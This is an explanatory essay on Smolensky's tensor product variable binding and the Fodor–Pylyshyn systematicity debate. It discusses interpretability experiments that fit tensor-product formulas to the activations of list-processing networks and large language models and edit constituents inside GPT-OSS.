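Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, proposed a scheme in which all the words and positions can share the same units. He calls the positions roles and the things that occupy them fillers. Each role and each filler has a vector. The scheme binds a filler to a role by taking the tensor product of their vectors, which multiplies every number in one by every number in the other. The sum of these products represents the whole sentence.

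Let the vector for "subject" be (1, 1) and the vector for "object" be (1, −1). The verb is the same in both sentences, so we can leave it out. Two numbers for the filler and two for the role make four products, which need four units:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats as subject | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Dogs as object | 3 | −3 | 1 | −1 |
| **Cats chase dogs** | 4 | −2 | 3 | 1 |
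| Dogs as subject | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Cats as object | 1 | −1 | 2 | −2 |
| **Dogs chase cats** | 4 | 2 | 3 | −1 |

The two sentences now have different activations. To find the subject of the first one, we multiply units 1 and 2 by the two numbers for "subject" and add the results, which gives 4 × 1 + (−2) × 1 = 2. Doing the same with units 3 and 4 gives 3 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 4. Dividing the result, (2, 4), by 2, the squared length of the role's vector, gives (1, 2), the vector for "cats". The same calculation with the numbers for "object" gives (6, 2) before the division, which is twice the vector for "dogs".

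This simple method works because the two role vectors are orthogonal. If "subject" were (1, 0) and "object" were (1, 1), the activations for "cats chase dogs" would be 4, 3, 3 and 1, and the method would give (4, 3) as the subject, which is the sum of "cats" and "dogs". Smolensky proved that the fillers can still be recovered exactly as long as no role's vector is a weighted sum of the others. Here, using (1, −1) to find the subject gives 4 − 3 = 1 and 3 − 1 = 2, which is "cats" again. Exact recovery requires each role vector to have at least as many numbers as there are roles in use. Beyond that limit, recovery gradually becomes less accurate as the fillers mix with one another.

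The binding problem can also recur when a network combines whole sentences. If it adds its representations of "cats chase dogs" and "boys chase girls" using only roles such as subject and object, the total is the same as for "cats chase girls" and "boys chase dogs". It needs further roles, such as "subject of the first clause", to keep the sentences apart.

Different vectors for the same words and roles would have changed all the numbers in the table, but the recovery method would still work. In *Invariants for neural automata*, Uria-Albizuri, Carmantini and colleagues (2023) point out that such codes are usually arbitrary. They prove that a measure like a network's average activity can depend on the choice of code, so it may reveal little about the computation.

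### Whether the parts are really there

Smolensky's work on this scheme began as a response to a dilemma posed by Fodor and Pylyshyn. They argued that a network without constituents cannot explain systematicity, while a network with constituents and processes that respond to them merely implements a Classical system, as a chip implements LISP. A theory based on the second kind of network would then describe the mind's hardware and leave the Classical theory of thought unchanged.

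Smolensky rejected both options. He thought the information in a network often has a useful symbolic description, but that the processing usually consists of many weak constraints acting at once, and only occasionally of rules applied in sequence. He also thought a network that just implemented a symbolic program would be as brittle as the program.

Fodor and McLaughlin (1991, first published 1990) replied in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* that his constituents are not really there. Nobody can write "A&B" on a tape without writing "A". But when the four units above have the values 4, −2, 3 and 1, no group of them has the values for "cats", or for "cats as subject". A mathematician can calculate those vectors from the pattern, but the pattern is also the sum of (2, 0, 0, 1) and (2, −2, 3, 0), and of infinitely many other pairs. Fodor and McLaughlin argued that constituents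 which are not present cannot cause anything, so they cannot explain why thought is systematic. They added that a designer can use tensor products to build a systematic network, but can just as easily build one that is not systematic. The scheme would therefore show that a network can be systematic, but would not explain why minds always are.

The philosopher Tim van Gelder, who had already written about the issue in *Compositionality and the Explanation of Cognitive Processes* (1989), accepted that the parts are not physically present but denied that they need to be. He called the Classical kind of structure concatenative, because the whole contains its parts as written marks. Structure is functionally compositional if general and reliable methods can build the whole from its parts and recover the parts from the whole.

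Ordinary numbers can have structure of this second kind. If "cats" is 1 and "dogs" is 2, a sentence can be stored as 2 to the power of its subject times 3 to the power of its object. "Cats chase dogs" is then 2 × 9 = 18, and "dogs chase cats" is 4 × 3 = 12. Anyone can recover the subject and object by factoring the number, although neither digit of 18 means "cats".

*Syntactic transformations on distributed representations* (Chalmers, 1990) gives evidence that functional structure is more than a form of storage, because a process can use the parts without first unpacking them. One part of the network it describes learned to compress sentences into patterns of activity. Another part learned to turn the pattern for an active sentence directly into the pattern for the passive version, and it also worked on sentences outside its training set. The operation depended on the structure of the sentence,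 even though it never extracted the individual words.

Niklasson and van Gelder (1994) wrote in *On being systematically connectionist* that they knew of no major supporter of the Classical view who had conceded the point in print. In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, Fodor (1997) still objected that Smolensky's vectors only encode Classical trees, and that trees with no causal role cannot explain anything.

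Other philosophers disagreed about whether a network that uses tensor products is a Classical system. Guarini, in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, argued that such a network can account for systematic representations without implementing a Classical system, because its symbolic structure and its processing are at different levels. Aydede, in *Language of Thought*, argued that the Classical view never depended on concatenation. If so, a network that explains systematicity in Smolensky's way would be a new and interesting kind of Classical system.

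Much of this dispute is about the word "Classical", but researchers can test the charge about causes. If "cats as subject" is a real part of a network's state, changing that part alone should change what the network does with the subject and nothing else. The networks of 1990 were poorly suited to this test, usually because their designers had chosen the representations or because the tasks were tiny.

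### Networks that manipulate lists

McCoy and colleagues, who include Smolensky, looked for tensor products in networks that nobody had designed to contain them. Their method is called DISCOVER. Its first use here was on small networks with two halves, an encoder that turns a list of letters into a vector and a decoder that produces an output from that vector. The researchers proceed in four steps:

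1. Train the network on its task, such as reversing lists, and leave it alone from then on.
2. Choose a set of roles that the letters in a list might have.
3. Train a formula to imitate the encoder's vectors. The formula adds up the tensor products of fillers and roles, multiplies the total by a matrix and adds a constant vector. Training can adjust only the filler and role vectors, the matrix and the constant.
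4. Give the formula's vectors to the original decoder, and count how often it produces the whole output correctly.

If the decoder still works, the formula has replaced the entire encoder. McCoy and colleagues tried five sets of roles, which they call role schemes. For the list Q M Z C, the letter M has these roles:

| Role scheme | Role of M | Possible roles in lists of up to six letters |
|---|---|---|
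| Left-to-right | second | 6 |
| Right-to-left | third from the end | 6 |
| Bidirectional | second, and third from the end | 21 |
| Neighbours | between Q and Z | 729 |
| Bag of words | present | 1 |

The neighbour scheme comes from Rumelhart and McClelland's past-tense network. The bag-of-words scheme is the case with no structure, because it gives every letter the same role.

McCoy and colleagues trained networks of four designs, including recurrent networks and transformers, to copy a list, reverse it, or take letters alternately from its start and end. They trained ten networks for each combination of design and task. With bidirectional roles, the formula's average accuracy was above 99% for 11 of the 12 combinations and 97.3% for the other. The bag of words did badly every time. The neighbour scheme was always worse than the bidirectional one even though it has far more roles, so having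 many adjustable vectors is not enough for success.

The simpler schemes show that the structure depends on the task. Left-to-right roles generally suited networks that copy, and right-to-left roles suited networks that reverse. When the task was to sort letters alphabetically, so their original order did not matter, even the bag of words worked reasonably well.

The formula could easily have failed, because it is much less flexible than the networks. With left-to-right roles, for example, it implies that the vector for Q M Z, minus the vector for Q S, plus the vector for V S, equals the vector for V M Z. Few of the ways a network could encode lists would obey such rules, so the result is more informative than the matches Sutter and colleagues obtained by allowing any reversible translation.

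### Full stops in seven language models

Each layer of a language model produces a vector for every token, so the model has no single vector for a sentence. McCoy and colleagues guessed that the vector for a full stop might summarise the sentence before it. They tested this at five layers in each of seven models: Gemma-3-27b, GPT-2-XL, GPT-OSS-20b, Pythia-12b, Qwen3-14b, OLMo-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8b.

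They first trained a separate decoder to reconstruct the preceding words from the full stop's vector alone. It was always right for sentences such as "The spy helped the poet". It usually got more than 85% of word lists exactly right, and more than half of the longer sentences with varied grammar. They then fitted the formula to the full stops' vectors and gave its output to the same decoder. With suitable roles, the decoder did about as well on this output as on the models' own vectors, or better.

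For the longer sentences, roles based on word order worked much better than roles based on grammar. This held even when McCoy and colleagues retrained the decoder to produce a grammatical analysis instead of the sentence. A full stop therefore seems to store mainly the position of each word.

At the middle layer of GPT-OSS, the decoder reconstructed 71% of the longer sentences from the model's own vectors and, surprisingly, 96% from the formula's imitations of them, although it had trained only on the model's own. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the model has a noisy form of the symbolic structure and the formula has a clean one. Part of the gain has a simpler explanation, which is that the formula receives the words of the sentence and their positions, so it can supply information missing from the model's vector at the full stop. The decoder must still be able to read that information,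 which supports their view that it had learned to rely on the symbolic structure.

The experiment also leaves open whether the language models themselves use the structure, since the decoder was a new network.

### Replacing the input to GPT-OSS

For a stricter test, McCoy and colleagues put the formula's vectors back into a language model. They chose GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, and six tasks for which somebody could write an exact program:

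- arithmetic, such as 7 + −6 × 3
- choosing the conclusion that follows from two premises
- predicting the output of a short Python program
- making an active sentence passive
- changing a sentence from the past tense to the present
- turning a statement into a yes-or-no question

They left the instructions and worked examples in the prompt as they were because these never changed. They replaced everything after them, at every token and in all 25 layers, and then let the model answer. This took more than 3,000 hours on high-end graphics cards.

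The best role scheme assumes that each token's vector represents that token and all earlier ones, and it uses positions that suit the task, such as "subject noun" for a sentence or "second letter in the list x" for a program. In "The spy helped the poet", the vector for "poet" represents all five words, and the role of "spy" in that vector combines the position of "spy" (subject noun) with the position of "poet" (object noun). With these roles, GPT-OSS answered almost as accurately as usual on every task. The largest average loss was 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic. Schemes in which each vector represents only its own token did worse.

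In this test, the researchers' program identified which noun was the subject and which list was x, and the formula used its answers, so GPT-OSS did not have to analyse the sentence itself. The result shows that GPT-OSS can work from vectors with this structure, which makes it likely that its own vectors are similar.

### Editing one part

The strongest evidence comes from editing vectors that the networks themselves produced. *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks* (Soulos and colleagues, 2019) does this with a method called constituent surgery, which subtracts the formula's vector for one filler in its role and adds the vector for another.

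In the worked example, suppose the vector for "birds" is (2, 0), so that "birds as subject" is (2, 2, 0, 0). If we take the activations for "cats chase dogs", which are 4, −2, 3 and 1, subtract "cats as subject" and add "birds as subject", we get 5, −1, 1 and −1. All four units have changed, but when we recover the fillers as before, the subject is now "birds" and the object is still "dogs".

In the small list networks, such edits almost always had the intended effect. In GPT-OSS, McCoy and colleagues tried 31 types of edit, with 100 examples of each, and on average 90.3% of them produced the answer that the edited input should have. They changed the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 to an 8, for instance, and the model answered −34 instead of −14. That edit replaced one filler with another, while other edits kept the same fillers and changed only their roles. The table has examples of both:

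| Edit | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Change one number in a calculation | 97.8% |
| Swap two numbers in a calculation | 97.8% |
| Change which function a program calls | 95% |
| Move a letter from one list to another in a program | 95% |
| Move an adjective from the object to the subject | 98% |
| Move a prepositional phrase from the object to the subject | 89.2% |
| Move a relative clause from the object to the subject | 95.8% |

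All but one of these are above the average for the 31 types, so some of the others must have worked noticeably less well. Moving a relative clause is the most impressive edit, because a verb inside it may have to change from singular to plural to agree with its new noun, and GPT-OSS made that change.

Editing the vector of a word's own token was usually enough to replace the word, but moving the word also required changes to the vectors of other tokens. GPT-OSS therefore seems to store what a word is mostly in the vector of its own token, and to spread information about the sentence's structure over the vectors of many tokens.

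McCoy and colleagues tested whether these edits changed only a word's position in the sequence, without involving grammar. They used pairs of sentences such as "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian" and "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian". In both, they moved "popular" from fifth place to eighth so that it described the librarian. The moves differ grammatically because the librarian is the object of the verb in the first sentence and part of a phrase about the tutor in the second. If only word order mattered, the edit for one sentence would also work in the other. For this pair it never did, while the correct edits always worked. The contrast was weaker for some relative clauses, where the wrong edit succeeded up to 61% of the time.

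### Combinations that the formula had not seen

A successful imitation does not by itself show that a network binds fillers to roles, because the formula can also imitate a network that has an unrelated vector for every filler-role pair. It does this by learning each pair separately. McCoy and colleagues built such a network, and the formula imitated it almost perfectly.

The formula's training therefore left out some pairs of letter and position. For example, it included no lists with C in third place, but it did include lists with C elsewhere and lists with other letters in third place. If the network builds C-in-third-place from a vector for C and a vector for third place, the formula should get the new pair right. If the network uses an unrelated vector for that pair, the formula can do no better than chance. When a list has three such pairs, putting the three leftover letters into the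 three empty places at random gives the right order one time in six.

The formula failed this test on the network with unrelated vectors, as it should have. On the trained networks, it nearly always did much better than guessing, including on the full stops in all seven language models and on five of the six tasks for GPT-OSS. To get these results, McCoy and colleagues had to add a penalty that favors fewer numbers for each filler and role. In preliminary tests on three of the language models, accuracy on new pairs was zero without the penalty and between 86% and 90% with it.

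Arithmetic was the exception. In the preliminary tests, with two new pairs in each calculation, the formula was right 43% of the time, while the best guessing strategy would be right 50% of the time. GPT-OSS may have something closer to separate vectors for "3 as the first number" and "3 as the second number", which is feasible with few numbers and positions. The test was also hard, because it held out a third of the digits from each position. Either way, the successful edits to calculations are not evidence of binding, because unrelated vectors would also allow them.

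### Similar findings in other networks

Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, examined a network trained on the board game Othello. Earlier researchers had found a separate direction in its activations for the state of each square. Lee and colleagues showed that these directions can be calculated from one set of vectors for squares, one set for colours, and a matrix that combines the two. Some of the separate features that researchers find in language models may likewise be parts of a larger structure.

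The essay *Reading Made-Up Minds* reports a different solution to a binding problem. If someone tells a language model that Anna believes a cup is blue when it is really red, the model has to store two colours for one cup. According to the essay, the stored colours are not labelled by whose view they represent. A separate part of the activations, at the question, selects either Anna's belief or reality. Changing that part switches the answer without changing the stored colours. This resembles a pointer in a program more than a tensor product, so networks may have more than one way to track what belongs to what.

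A network can also have discrete states that have no constituents. In *Automata in Space*, Llarena (2024) studied small recurrent networks that decide, for example, whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. As a network reads the string, its activations jump between regions that correspond to the states of a finite automaton, in this case "odd so far" and "even so far". Llarena could explain the network completely without saying what any single unit means. But "odd so far" has no parts that are also representations, so this network would fail Fodor and Pylyshyn's test.

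### What the edits mean for the old dispute

The edits to GPT-OSS are good evidence against Fodor and McLaughlin's claim that such constituents cannot be causes. They are right that no group of units contains the subject, and that the activations can be split into many different pairs of vectors. But most of these splits would be useless for predicting what GPT-OSS does after an edit. The split into fillers and roles predicts it about nine times out of ten, and outside arithmetic it also extends to new combinations. Someone could still object that a cause must occupy its own units, but by that standard a radio station would not be a cause of what a listener hears, because its signal shares the aerial with all the others.

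This makes the other half of the dilemma more pressing, since a network with constituents that affect its behaviour might be a mere implementation. McCoy and colleagues answer with limitivism, their name for Smolensky's 1988 view that networks approach symbol systems as an ideal limit but in practice are only approximately symbolic. They point to the edits that failed and to the noise in the full stops. These departures from the ideal could be plain errors, but McCoy and colleagues are more interested in the possibility that they help networks deal with the parts of language that follow no strict rule.

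Their experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations, because a simple program could do all six tasks perfectly, so any departure from symbolic structure looks like a mistake. Chater and Oaksford's test is whether a description in terms of symbols can completely explain the behaviour. It would reveal more on tasks that no known program does well, which McCoy and colleagues have not yet tried.

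Their account also describes only the representations, not the processes that make and use them, and Fodor and Pylyshyn required both. McCoy and colleagues do not claim that GPT-OSS calculates tensor products, and they compare their work to describing a finished feather without explaining how it grew. They also chose the roles themselves and assumed the same ones in every layer. A formula with more roles than the network uses can still succeed, so the network's scheme may be simpler than theirs. Soulos and colleagues had used a version of the method that finds the roles automatically, though on much smaller networks.

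All of this depends on running the network. For most of the tasks, McCoy and colleagues fitted their formula to GPT-OSS's activations on about 200,000 examples. Nobody has yet derived the vectors for "subject" and "object" from a large model's weights alone, and a reader with only the weights would not know to look for these roles.

### Failures to generalise

Networks have often struggled with new combinations of familiar parts, which should be easy for them if they build their representations from reusable parts. In 2020, Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen trained networks to translate English sentences into a logical notation. The networks got between 96% and 99% of ordinary test sentences right, but only 16% to 35% of sentences that used familiar words or phrases in new ways. For example, a network that had seen "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when the word was an object.

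Large language models have had similar trouble. In 2025 Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell published tests of GPT models, up to GPT-4, on puzzles such as "if a b c d changes to a b c e, what does i j k l change to?" With the alphabet reordered, people still did well, but the models became much less accurate. These models are several generations old, so the result is weak evidence about current ones, but it shows that a model can solve a puzzle in its usual form without having a rule that works for any alphabet.

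McCoy and colleagues suggest how both findings could be true. The older program word2vec gives every word its own vector, and training adjusts each one separately. Researchers reported that subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen". But if "queen" had never occurred in the training text, its vector would have stayed arbitrary, and the sum would not have matched it. Training can therefore produce a regular structure among the combinations a network has seen without extending it to others.

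GPT-OSS's representations may be systematic because its training text left few gaps. The tests with new pairs do not rule this out, because McCoy and colleagues withheld those pairs from their formula, but the model itself had probably seen almost every common noun as both a subject and an object. The language models that could name a celebrity's parent, but often could not name the celebrity when given the parent, show what happens where there is a gap.

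Fodor and Pylyshyn thought only a built-in system of constituents could explain why people never have such gaps. GPT-OSS shows that a network can learn something close to constituents. But it was trained on far more words than any child hears, so it does not show that people acquire theirs the same way.
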